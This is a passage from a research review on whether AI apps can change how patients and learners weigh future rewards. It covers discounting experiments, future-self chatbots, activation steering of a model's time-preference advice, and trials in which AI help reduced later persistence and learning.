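When the worth falls to 6, the app harms the patient who is four steps from recovery. Without the app, carrying on is worth 1.14 to this patient and quitting is worth 1, so the patient continues the exercises. With the app, carrying on is worth 0.98, so the patient quits, even though the programme has become half as hard. With or without the app, a patient three steps away exercises and a patient five steps away quits. A trial that enrolled only people close to recovery would therefore miss the harm.

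## Whether an AI can change how people weigh the future

The app can also try to get the patient to give recovery more weight, without making the session any easier. In the chainworld, this means raising the patient's discount factor for an evening. With real people, researchers have to infer the discount factor from choices to tell whether it has risen, and the result depends partly on how they ask.

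### Measuring discounting

Most studies offer people a choice between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. Aliaev and Kiss (2025), in *A One-Sentence Nudge Against Present Focus*, gave first-year students in Budapest eight choices between 10,000 forints (about 25 euros) at once and a larger sum, ranging from 10,200 to 12,000, two weeks later. A student who turns down 10,600 but accepts 10,800 has a two-week discount factor of about 10,000/10,800, or 0.93. To make the choices matter, the experimenters paid ten randomly chosen students according to one of their answers. Of the 210 students, 43 never accepted the later sum. They turned down a 20 percent return over two weeks, which compounds to more than 11,000 percent a year, so they were probably following a rule such as "always take the cash" rather than weighing the two sums.

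Every choice on this list includes money now, so the list cannot separate steady impatience from present bias. In the notation used earlier, with weekly steps, it measures $\beta\delta^2$. A second list comparing money in ten weeks with money in twelve would measure $\delta^2$ alone, and dividing the first result by the second would give $\beta$.

Money is also an imperfect substitute for the things people give up on. A student offered 12,000 forints in two weeks can borrow or spend savings today, so the decision to wait may depend on the student's bank balance or trust in the experimenter. Nobody can borrow an exercise session, so some researchers offer choices about real effort, such as a little work today or more work next week. The people Le Bouc and Pessiglione tested discounted future effort more steeply than future reward, so an app could make a patient more willing to wait for rewards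 without changing how light Thursday's session looks on Sunday.

*AI-Powered Episodic Future Thinking* (Ahmadi, Rockwell and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who discount the future steeply also tend to have a higher body mass index, eat more and exercise less, both at the time and later. These links would be unlikely if the measured discount rate were mostly noise. But the rate also shifts easily with the wording of the question. Aliaev and Kiss list several changes that affect people's choices, such as giving a date instead of a delay, or labelling the immediate sum "today with a penalty".

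The result can even depend on how discounting is scored. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, had people recall episodes from their past before a discounting task. Discounting fell by one common measure, the area under a curve of each person's valuations, but not by the hyperbolic model. In a second experiment, recalling memories reduced discounting no more than counting did.

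### Imagining a future event

The best-studied way to reduce discounting is episodic future thinking, which Nofshin and colleagues proposed as something an app could use. It usually has four steps:

1. The person lists events they are looking forward to at several points in the future, such as a wedding next month and a holiday in six months.
2. They describe each event in detail, including where they are, who is there and how they feel, as if it were happening now.
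3. They choose between sooner and later money. Beside each later sum they see a reminder of the event they have planned for about that date.
4. Researchers compare their choices with those of people who saw no reminders, or who described recent events instead.

The shoulder patient might imagine the first swim of the summer, then see a reminder of it on their phone when deciding whether to exercise.

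*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found the expected fall in discounting in 20 of 24 such experiments. That is a good record, but it doesn't show how large the effects were. Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology*, describe the effect as reliable but variable in size, and suspect that the control groups are part of the reason. Control participants recall "recent" events, which have ranged from yesterday to twelve days ago, and remembering can itself lead people to think about the future. When it does, the exercise looks less effective than it is.

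The imagined events have to lie in the future. *Putting prospection into practice* describes an experiment by Lin and Epstein in which imagining future events reduced discounting more than imagining present ones. Pleasant and neutral future events did not differ significantly in their effect, so a better mood is an unlikely explanation. In O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein's *Mix and Match* (2018), which had 160 participants, future events also reduced discounting compared with recent ones, even though some participants' event dates did not match the payment dates.

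A harder problem is that participants may guess the study's purpose. Someone who has just described a wedding in six months, and then sees the wedding beside a sum payable in six months, can easily work out which answer the researcher hopes for. If the money is hypothetical, they lose nothing by giving that answer. A control group that recalls last week's dinner doesn't solve this, because those participants have much less to guess. Larger samples don't solve it either. In *Primed for Health*, 783 people who did a single short exercise in thinking about the future showed less discounting than 747 who did a neutral exercise. Chance is an unlikely explanation with this many people, but the same difference could have appeared if the first group had simply understood what the exercise was for.

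Behaviour is a better check, since eating or smoking less is harder than changing an answer on a questionnaire. Five of the experiments in the systematic review measured behaviour as well as discounting, and found reductions in smoking and calorie intake, among other things. In one of them, with 94 female students, those who imagined future events involving food ate fewer calories than those who recalled past ones. But thinking about an event involving food may also remind people of their diet, which could reduce eating without any change in patience.

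The measured discount rate can also change without a change in behaviour, even when both are measured correctly. In the simplified chain, a patient five steps from recovery with a discount factor of 0.8 quits. Raising the factor to 0.85 increases patience, but the patient still quits because the quitting point moves only to 4.78 steps. The patient starts exercising only when the factor passes about 0.864. A trial could therefore find a clear average change in discounting and almost no change in what people do, if few of them were near the quitting point.

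### A one-sentence prompt

Describing seven future events takes time, so a quicker version would appeal to anyone building an app. The Budapest experiment tested about the quickest version possible, in which half the students saw one extra sentence before choosing: "Think carefully about all the possibilities that money would provide you."

Those students accepted the later sum slightly earlier in the list, on average at position 4.45 instead of 5.15. (A lower number means more patience, and 9 means the student never accepted.) The estimated effect was 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Aliaev and Kiss calculate that a sample of this size had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.39 standard deviations or larger, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. The simplest estimate is compatible with anything from a gain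 in patience of about one and a half places on the list to a negligible loss.

The sentence also differs from episodic future thinking, which depends on imagining a particular day. It is about uses of money, and a student could follow it by imagining what 10,000 forints would buy that evening. The result is therefore no evidence against the full exercise, but it does make it doubtful that an assistant could do much by adding a line about the future to its replies.

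### Chatbots that help people imagine the future

A language model can offer a middle option between a single sentence and an interview with a clinician. Ahmadi and colleagues built EFTeacher, a chatbot based on GPT-4-Turbo. It explains the exercise, shows good and bad examples, and asks where the event takes place, who is there and how it feels. It then turns the answers into a three- or four-sentence description, which the person can revise. Each participant did this for seven dates, from one month to ten years ahead.

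The 25 adults with obesity who tried the chatbot gave it about 90 out of 100 for usability and rated most of the descriptions as very vivid. Several complained of repetition, and the team plans to cut the seven dates to four. The study shows that people will do the exercise with a chatbot and like the product, but it did not measure discounting or eating, so it doesn't show whether the exercise changes either.

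Participants disagreed about who had done the imagining. One said the chatbot had brought their feelings to life "with little effort on my part", while another felt they had come up with every story themselves. Who does the imagining could matter more than usability. When an AI wrote people's goals for them, they felt less ownership of the goals and acted on them less. If the exercise helps because people imagine the scene themselves, a chatbot that writes a beautiful scene from a few words could remove that benefit. Comparing scenes people write themselves with scenes a model writes for them would test this.

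Other chatbots simulate the user at an older age to strengthen future self-continuity, the sense of being connected to the person one will become. In an early example, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues' *Future You* (2024), people aged 18 to 30 answered questions about their lives and hopes and uploaded a photograph. GPT-3.5 then wrote a life story for each of them at 60 and answered their messages in that character. Its replies appeared beside an artificially aged version of the photograph.

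In a later paper also called *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) used Claude 4 and compared three formats (text, a clone of the participant's voice and a talking avatar) with a neutral voice chatbot. In *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026) followed Dutch first-year students for six months after a three-week programme with an avatar of themselves ten years older, either in an app or in virtual reality. The comparison group only set goals. In *Chatbot-Based Future-Thinking Interventions For Reducing Impulsivity and Promoting Healthier Dietary Choices*, Enkmann, Beermann and colleagues (2026) tested one chatbot that played a future self and another that led people through future-thinking exercises.

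| Trial | People | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 344 | Self-continuity rose, anxiety fell | Consideration of future consequences |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 92 | Self-continuity and vividness rose | Hope and mood, compared with the control group |
| Van Gelder and colleagues | 321 | Identification with the future self rose; weekly goal achievement was higher in virtual reality | Impulsivity questionnaire, grades |
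| Enkmann and colleagues | 381 | The future-thinking exercises showed promise in making the future more relatable | Impulsivity, food choice |

All four trials suggest that such a system can make the future feel closer or more real, but the evidence is weaker for outcomes closer to choices. In the first trial, self-continuity rose by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, but people who only answered the questions about their lives also gained 0.22 points, so the questionnaire may account for about half the gain. Albrecht and colleagues report in their abstract that emotional well-being and motivation improved more than in the control group, but they based this on comparing each group with its own earlier scores. When they compared the groups with one another and corrected for the number of tests, the gains were no longer significant.

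In an apparent exception, virtual reality improved weekly goal achievement by 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect. But an experimenter guided students in that group in setting their goals each week, while students in the other two groups set theirs alone. That guidance could plausibly produce such a difference with or without an avatar. Students also rated their own achievement, and the rating included how often they had thought about the goal and how hard they had worked. The app, which offered no help from an experimenter, produced no clear gain. Its use also fell, with 85 percent of users checking in on at least five days in the first week and 49 percent doing so in the third.

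Enkmann and colleagues' trial is the most informative of the four about patience. It was randomized and preregistered, and it had active control groups. Neither chatbot affected impulsivity or food choices. This is hard to reconcile with the 24 earlier experiments, 20 of which succeeded. The chatbots may have delivered the exercise poorly, or small samples and participants' willingness to please may have inflated the earlier results. For now, the chatbot results are the better guide to what an app is likely to achieve.

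### Waiting for an AI

AI help can also make people less patient as a side effect. In *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that people made more impatient choices when they believed an AI agent, rather than a human one, was helping them. They argue that AI makes people think of fast processing, which makes delays feel longer.

*Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, participants imagined booking a holiday and asked either a human specialist or a chatbot for advice. Everyone waited twenty seconds for the answer and, before seeing it, chose between a rebate of 30 dollars immediately or 35 dollars in four weeks. Participants waiting for the chatbot chose the 30 dollars more often than those waiting for the specialist, and they also said that four weeks felt further away. Later experiments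 changed one feature at a time.

| Set-up | Effect of having an AI agent |
|---|---|
| The person waits for an answer, and the delay is a length of time | More choices of the sooner money |
| The experimenters say that the AI takes extra time to analyse the data | None |
| The answer comes instantly | None |
| The later payment has a date, such as October 17, instead of "one month" | None |

These results fit a change in felt time better than a change in the discount factor. Let $s$ be how long a week feels, with 1 as normal. A reward $A$ that is $t$ weeks away then has the value

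$$V=A\gamma^{st}.$$

Suppose someone with a weekly discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.965 is choosing between 30 dollars now and 35 dollars in four weeks. Normally, the 35 dollars are worth 30.35 dollars to them now, so they wait. If the four weeks feel like five, the 35 dollars are worth 29.29, and they take the 30. A researcher who counts in calendar weeks would infer a discount factor of 0.956 and conclude that the person had become less patient, although $\gamma$ had not changed. A delay given as a calendar date is less likely to feel longer, which would explain why the effect disappeared.

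Two further experiments strengthen the case, because people waiting for an AI chose as a more patient person would. One offered food assistance as either larger weekly payments for nine weeks or smaller ones for fifteen. An impatient person should want the larger payments, which bring more money early on, but those waiting for an AI leaned toward fifteen weeks, apparently because the extra six weeks of payments felt longer. In the other experiment, on car loans, they preferred shorter terms with higher monthly payments, whereas an impatient borrower would put off as much of the cost as possible. A stretched sense of duration predicts both results, since it makes six more weeks of income seem better and another year of repayments seem worse, while a lower discount factor predicts the opposite.

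Borrowers on LendingTree, where an algorithm selects the loan offers, also took shorter loans than the industry average in the third quarter of 2022. This is weak support, because people who use such a site may differ from other borrowers. The experiments are better evidence, but they mostly involved imagined purchases and waits of fifteen or twenty seconds, and the stretched sense of time may not last beyond the visit.

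If the effect did last, it could make people quit. Suppose each step in the simplified chain felt a quarter longer than it was. The quitting point would fall from 4.11 steps to 3.64, as it would if the discount factor dropped from 0.8 to about 0.76, and the patient four steps from recovery would stop. Both causes change the quitting point in the same way, but their remedies differ. Someone who discounts steeply might need weeks of practice at imagining the future. For someone whose sense of time has stretched, it might be enough for the app to answer faster, or to write "17 October" instead of "in ten weeks".

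### Time preference in a model's advice

People also ask language models directly whether to take money now or wait, and the answers imply a discount factor, just as a student's do. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave twelve models a price list with sums of about 20 cents. They told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the discount factors its answers implied under each instruction. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came close to it. Some, including GPT-4o, shifted in the wrong direction. When told to act as an AI and given no instruction about time, the two responsive models gave future-oriented answers.

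These models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current assistants. The successes matter more because they mean whoever writes a model's hidden instructions can make its advice more or less patient. Twenty cents is also a strange basis for advice, because people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. The paper did not test whether the models' answers about 20 cents match what they would recommend about a pension.

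Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed the advice given by Qwen3-32B, an open model, by altering its internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Mráz and Shenk recorded these numbers for short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions, then subtracted the short-term average from the long-term average. The result was a direction they could add to the model's numbers, or subtract from them, while it wrote its answers.

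They then asked the model, as a user would, whether to take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. None of the training questions had this form. The table gives results for one layer, averaged over all delays.

| Steering | How many times larger the later sum had to be | Share of answers recommending the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly toward the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
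| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Strongly toward the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

The effect was greatest at long delays. For the model to recommend waiting ten years, the later sum had to be more than 56 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering. The true ratio may be higher, because under short-term steering the model recommended the immediate money even when the later sum was a hundred times the immediate one.

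Steering this strong is imprecise. It changed the model's internal numbers by up to 63 percent of their usual magnitude, and Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their direction may also carry other differences between the answers, such as urgency or abstraction. On a travel-planning test, moderate steering toward the long term made the model's plans more sensible, but the strongest setting made them worse. The researchers did not compare steering with telling the model to think long-term, which would be easier for most companies.

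Neither paper tested a human user. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* offers some evidence that talking to an AI can change what people intend to do. It reports on an experiment with almost 200 people facing a difficult decision. Participants who spoke with three simulated future selves, one of whom had followed a path the AI had suggested, said they would choose that path 20 percent of the time. The AI had added an option they might not have considered, which is different from leading them to give the future more weight.

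A user who follows an assistant's advice to wait for 35 dollars instead of taking a smaller sum now has made a more patient choice, but their discount factor may be the same as before. To find out whether the user had become more patient, a researcher would have to offer a new choice some days later, without the assistant. A company that shifts its users' patience without telling them raises a question of consent, even if the change lasts only as long as the advice.

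### From discounting to quitting

For the app to work, the exercise must reduce discounting, and that reduction must make the patient persist. The experiments on episodic future thinking mostly test the first effect, though a few also measure eating or smoking. Van Gelder and colleagues measured progress toward goals, but used a questionnaire about impulsivity instead of a discounting task. Enkmann and colleagues studied food choices, not whether anyone gave up on a goal.

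Le Bouc and Pessiglione's experiment comes closer than any of these because it linked people's discounting to how long they put off returning forms from home. But the researchers didn't try to change people's discounting, and returning a form late is not the same as abandoning a goal.

A direct test could randomly assign patients to imagine future events or recall recent ones. Researchers would measure discounting of money and exercise before and after, then record when each patient stopped exercising. They would also need to ask how burdensome the sessions felt. Imagining a summer swim might make tonight's exercises more pleasant or recovery seem more likely, and either could keep patients going without changing their patience.

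The simplified chain suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. If the sessions feel easier or recovery seems more likely, patients should be less inclined to quit, whatever the alternative. If they have become more patient, the effect should depend on the alternative. Those tempted by an evening of television should keep exercising for longer, while some of those tempted by a language course, whose reward is further away than recovery, should quit sooner.

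## What happens to persistence when the help is removed

Once the AI stops intervening, a patient in the chainworld behaves just like someone who never used the app. Nofshin and colleagues assumed this in their model and did not test it. Experiments since 2025 suggest that people who have had an AI do part of their work sometimes perform worse without it than people who never had it, and there is some evidence that they also give up sooner.

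### Three experiments with GPT-5

The most direct evidence on giving up comes from three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026).

In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, which rose in difficulty from 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. The assistant had each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. For the last three problems, the sidebar disappeared and both groups worked alone. Participants had been told that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

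People could skip any problem by clicking a button. They were paid the same whatever they answered and faced no penalty for a wrong answer, so they could enter an answer even if they doubted it. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a skip as a decision to stop trying.

The second experiment repeated the first with a short test beforehand. The third used reading questions like those in the SAT, a US college entrance exam. People answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three alone. Any answer that took less than five seconds counted as a skip. The table shows the results for the last three problems, with the AI group's figure first.

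| Experiment | People analysed | Skipped | Solved | Solved, as a share of problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 20% against 11% | 57% against 74% | 71% against 83% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 10% against 7% (not significant) | 71% against 77% | 79% against 83% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 8% against 1% | 76% against 89% | 83% against 90% |

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so giving up lowers the solve rate by itself. The last column, calculated from the other two, removes that effect by counting only attempted problems. The AI group got more of those wrong, even though people tend to skip the problems they find hardest, so it was worse at the task as well as more likely to give up.

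The first experiment has a serious selection problem. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to ensure everyone left could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying answers. Including people who failed attention checks, the researchers dropped 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If both groups began with the same share of weak participants, about a quarter of the final AI group were weak participants. They would explain the whole difference in skipping if they skipped about half of the last three problems, and nearly all of the difference in solving if they solved hardly any.

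Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped only those who failed all three or missed an attention check. This removed 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, and it was removed when the AI group lost the assistant. With these changes, the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 for problems solved and from 9 to 3 for problems skipped. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group still solved fewer of the final ones (78 percent against 85), but the difference in skipping was only two points and could easily be due to chance.

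In the reading experiment, the difference in skipping is statistically significant but based on few skipped questions. The AI group skipped about 20 of its 255 final questions, and the control group skipped two or three of 249. To check whether unequal dropout had caused the difference, Liu and colleagues removed the two weakest people from the AI group. Its skip rate fell from 8 to 6 percent, still significantly higher than the control group's.

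Liu and colleagues do not pool their experiments, but weighting the second and third by their precision gives an average increase in skipping of about 0.17 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.32). This effect of 10 to 15 minutes with an assistant is small but probably real. The evidence for worse performance is stronger than the evidence for giving up, although the paper's title gives them equal weight.

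Nobody knows how long either effect lasts. The final problems came straight after the assisted ones, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the impairment would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it grow or fade.

### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, the people in the AI group said how they had mainly used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Skipped at the end | Solved at the end |
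|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 13% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 5% | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 7% | 89% |
| Control group | 277 | 7% | 77% |

Because the participants chose how to use the assistant, the results don't establish that copying answers makes people give up or that hints prevent this. Someone who finds fractions tedious is more likely to ask for the answer, and also more likely to skip a problem later, with or without an AI.

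The results for the 37 people who said they didn't use the assistant show how much this sorting matters. Like the control group, they worked through the problems alone, and most never sent the assistant a message. Yet they solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the control group, most likely because they were better at fractions, or liked them more, from the beginning. The control group must contain the same mix of keen and reluctant people as the whole group given the assistant, so comparing it with only the answer-seekers means comparing a mixed group with a reluctant one.

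All the groups did about equally well on the pretest, which is somewhat reassuring. But the pretest had only three one-step problems, so it is a poor measure of how willing people are to struggle with a three-step one. Liu and colleagues accept that this part of their analysis is not necessarily causal. A causal test would randomly assign people to an assistant that gives only hints or one that gives only answers.

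In the two problem-solving studies in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who kept thinking for themselves while using an AI did better alone afterwards. As the paper acknowledges, its design also cannot establish that the thinking was the reason.

### Reasons to stop trying

A simple version of the quitting model covers a single fraction problem. Suppose someone values a correct answer at 4 points, in satisfaction or a sense of duty done, expects to succeed three times in four, and feels the effort as a loss of 2 points. Trying is worth $0.75\times4-2$, or 1 point, so they try. They will skip the problem if the effort comes to feel like a loss of 3.5 points, if they expect to succeed only 40 percent of the time, or if they value a correct answer at only 2 points. An observer who sees only the click on the skip button can't tell which of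 these changed.

Liu and colleagues propose two explanations, and each fits one of these inputs. The first concerns effort. When an assistant finishes problems in seconds, people may come to expect problems to take less time, so unaided work starts to feel laborious. They compare this to the way people get used to good fortune and then miss it. Each request for help could make the next unaided problem feel harder and another request more attractive.

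Their other explanation concerns how likely people think they are to succeed. People learn what they can do by working alone, and someone who has copied twelve answers has learned little about their own ability. This is plausible but incomplete, because poor self-knowledge makes people give up sooner only if they underestimate themselves. Someone who takes credit for the assistant's answers would overestimate their ability and should, if anything, attempt harder problems.

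The two explanations are just as hard to tell apart in the patient's chain. If the patient believes that only three in four sessions help, the quitting point moves from 4.11 steps to 3.19, almost exactly as far as a burden of 1.5 points moves it.

Other explanations are less worrying. The control group had practised twelve fraction problems without help and the AI group had not, so the AI group may actually have been less likely to succeed. People may also have resented losing a useful tool. The study tried to account for this by removing a sidebar from the control group, but losing three worked examples they had already seen is a much smaller loss than losing an AI that could answer every problem.

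The participants also had little at stake. A comment on Glessmer's (2026) blog post, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, objects that a flat fee rewards speed, that the participants had not come to learn anything, and that the commenter would not have felt like thinking either after a dozen questions with an AI. Both groups received the flat fee, so it cannot produce a difference between them by itself, but it could magnify one. When a correct answer is worth almost nothing, slight irritation is enough to make skipping the question the better choice. The same irritation might make no difference to someone trying to recover the use of an arm.

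Liu and colleagues measured neither effort cost nor discounting, so their results cannot distinguish among these explanations. The paper suggests that AI conditions people to expect immediate answers, but the results cannot show that it made anyone less patient. Discounting should hardly matter for a reward that is a minute away, unless the minute feels longer, as delays seemed to in the experiments on waiting for a chatbot.

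| Explanation | What changes | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work feels slower than it used to | Effort cost | Effort ratings after each problem, or the pay people would forgo to avoid another one |
| People don't know what they can do | Expected chance of success | Predictions before each problem, compared with results |
| People have practised less | Actual chance of success | A third group that spends the first phase on something unrelated |
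| People resent losing the tool | Willingness to cooperate | A group that knows exactly when the help will end |
| Little depends on the answer | Value of a correct answer | Pay for each correct answer |
| People have become less patient | Discount factor | Choices between sooner and later rewards, before and after |

If the third group, who had neither practised nor used an AI, skipped as many problems as the AI group, lost practice would be enough to explain the result, and using the AI would have done no more harm than taking a break from practice.

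In a later experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), about 700 people learned under one of five conditions, then took a test without AI and rated their mental effort from 1 to 9. Those who had learned with an ordinary AI assistant rated the test 0.20 points more effortful than those who had learned without AI, a difference well within chance. This is slight evidence against the idea that AI help makes later work without it feel harder. The experiment tests this only weakly, however, because the assistant hadn't made the learning feel easier (the two groups' ratings differed by 0.08 points), so there was little reason for the test to feel harder by contrast.

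### Lost practice

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) shows how people can miss out on practice when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026), and the AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

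The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had more practice at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The study did not measure whether people gave up on the quiz. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so someone who saw only the tasks would have thought the AI group was learning more.

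The AI group also found the tasks easier, but both groups found the quiz about equally hard. If easy work had made unaided work feel harder by contrast, the AI group should have found the quiz harder, especially as it knew less. With only 52 people, this is weak evidence against such an effect.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked. The seven people who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent on the quiz. Four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 percent, and four who kept asking it to find their errors averaged 24 percent and were the slowest. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86 percent. The groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so these figures have the same weakness as the comparison between people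 who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. They do suggest that different ways of using AI should be considered separately.

Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also raise a doubt about the fraction experiments. On one recruitment platform, 35 percent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after a stricter warning. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators. Anyone in their control group who secretly used a chatbot throughout would have solved more of the final problems and skipped fewer. People in the AI group could have cheated on the final problems too, so it is hard to say which way cheating would bias the result.

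In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid 124 people for each puzzle they solved. To solve one, they had to put six objects in order using five clues. People worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and cost some participants a tenth of what they earned for a solved puzzle, and others nearly a fifth. Those who paid the lower price asked for help about twice as often, though this difference was only marginally significant.

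In the final phase, all the groups placed the same number of objects correctly, but people who had previously received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had any. They apparently made up for their missing practice by working longer rather than giving up. The comparison with the fraction experiments isn't exact, because the bonuses were small, at most $1.50 for that phase, and no request revealed a whole solution. Still, the finding supports the objection about low stakes. People with less practice may spend extra time on problems when the outcome matters to them and skip problems when it doesn't.

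Lost practice is a smaller danger for the patient with the injured shoulder than for someone learning a language, where an app can do the task the learner is trying to master. The patient still has to do the arm raises, and losing practice at counting repetitions matters little.

### Twelve weeks of chess

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied help over a much longer period, with people who wanted to improve. They gave 216 chess club members a training app for 12 weeks. About half were 18 or younger, and all had trained for at least a year.

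In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played against a chess engine matched to their level. The app alerted them at certain positions where a best move existed, without revealing the move. After they moved, it confirmed their choice or showed what they had missed. A random half of the players could also press a button to reveal the best move whenever they wanted.

Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without the button improved by 64 percent and players with it by 30 percent. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again some weeks after the training, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The study is therefore much better evidence of a lasting effect than any test taken minutes after the help ends.

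Both groups had an AI, so the comparison is between two ways of giving help. Glessmer notes that club members who did not take part in the training improved less than either group, so even the players with the button may have been better off than they would have been without the app. But that comparison was not randomized, and people who sign up for 12 weeks of training are probably keener than people who don't.

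Players with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games. Many said that using it reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding. They disengaged while the help was still available, which resembles what happened when an AI wrote people's goals for them. In the quitting model, the button reduced both the effort a game took and the value of winning. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 percent fewer would have reduced it only from 64 percent to about 49, so most of the lost learning must have come from what happened within the games. Requests for help reduced learning in positions that were hard for the player but within reach, and made little difference in trivial or hopeless ones.

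The players knew this. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Yet requests for tips rose from about 5 per game in the first week to 11 in the last. When the researchers asked which kind of training players would choose in future, 40 percent of those with the button chose no tips at all, which was the group's most common answer.

This looks like present bias in people who are aware of it. Finding a move takes effort now but builds skill only later, so players who recognize their bias may prefer that someone take the button away. Kleinberg and Oren's result that removing options helps only people with present bias fits these players well. But a constant bias would not make requests double over 12 weeks. Requests could have grown because each use made unaided thinking feel harder, as Liu and colleagues suggest. The growth could also have come from habit, or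 from harder games if assisted wins led the app to choose a stronger engine.

More skilled players were just as likely to over-rely on the help button. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study were harmed less by having the button, but they still learned less than similar players without it. The later tests measured how well people played, not how soon they gave up on a difficult position, so the study provides better evidence about persistence during help than after it.

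### When people keep what they gained

Other experiments have found no harm after the help ends, and some have found a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI. Those students enjoyed the work more than the others and scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test without AI straight afterwards. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

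Students who could use the AI spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching for information. The test covered the subject rather than writing, so the AI left them more time for what was tested. In the fraction experiments, the AI did the work that the final problems tested. The students who used AI to draft their text wrote better essays at first but showed no improvement in the essays they wrote alone a week later. This fits the same explanation, although these students had also chosen how to use the AI.

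*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm. Less educated people who had used an AI on a work task did slightly better on follow-up questions without it than similar people who had not. But the questions came immediately and covered the same task, so people did not have to do new work independently. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students learning to write mathematical proofs got higher homework scores with AI, but there was no clear evidence that they did better on new proofs without it. One student said the AI made them more confident in a finished solution but not entirely more confident with new problems. This fits the idea that people learn little about their own ability from succeeding with help. Students who believed less in their ability also used the AI more, so low confidence may cause heavy use as well as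 result from it.

The longer-term evidence is less encouraging but also weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After adopting AI, students scored higher on homework but lower on closed-book exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed.

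These results are all about scores, which can fall even when people try as hard as ever, and can stay the same when people are less willing to continue. They therefore neither confirm nor refute the increase in skipping that Liu and colleagues found.

### Hints, limits and gradual withdrawal

The best evidence for giving hints comes from an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better in practice than students without it, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without AI. Another version of the assistant, which gave teacher-written hints and withheld the solutions, removed most or all of the harm. Unlike the people who asked for hints in the fraction experiment, these students did not choose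 which version they got.

The chess alerts are an even lighter hint, because they show players where to think without doing the thinking for them. A language app could do the same by marking the sentence that contains an error and letting the learner find it.

Another option is to limit how often people can ask for help. In the puzzle experiment, the group that paid the higher price for help made half as many requests as the group that paid the lower price, and in the final phase it was as fast as people who had never had an AI. A price discourages people from asking out of habit but still lets them get help when they are stuck. Hamsa Bastani suggests a 30-second wait before a hint or a fixed number of hints per session, which would work similarly.

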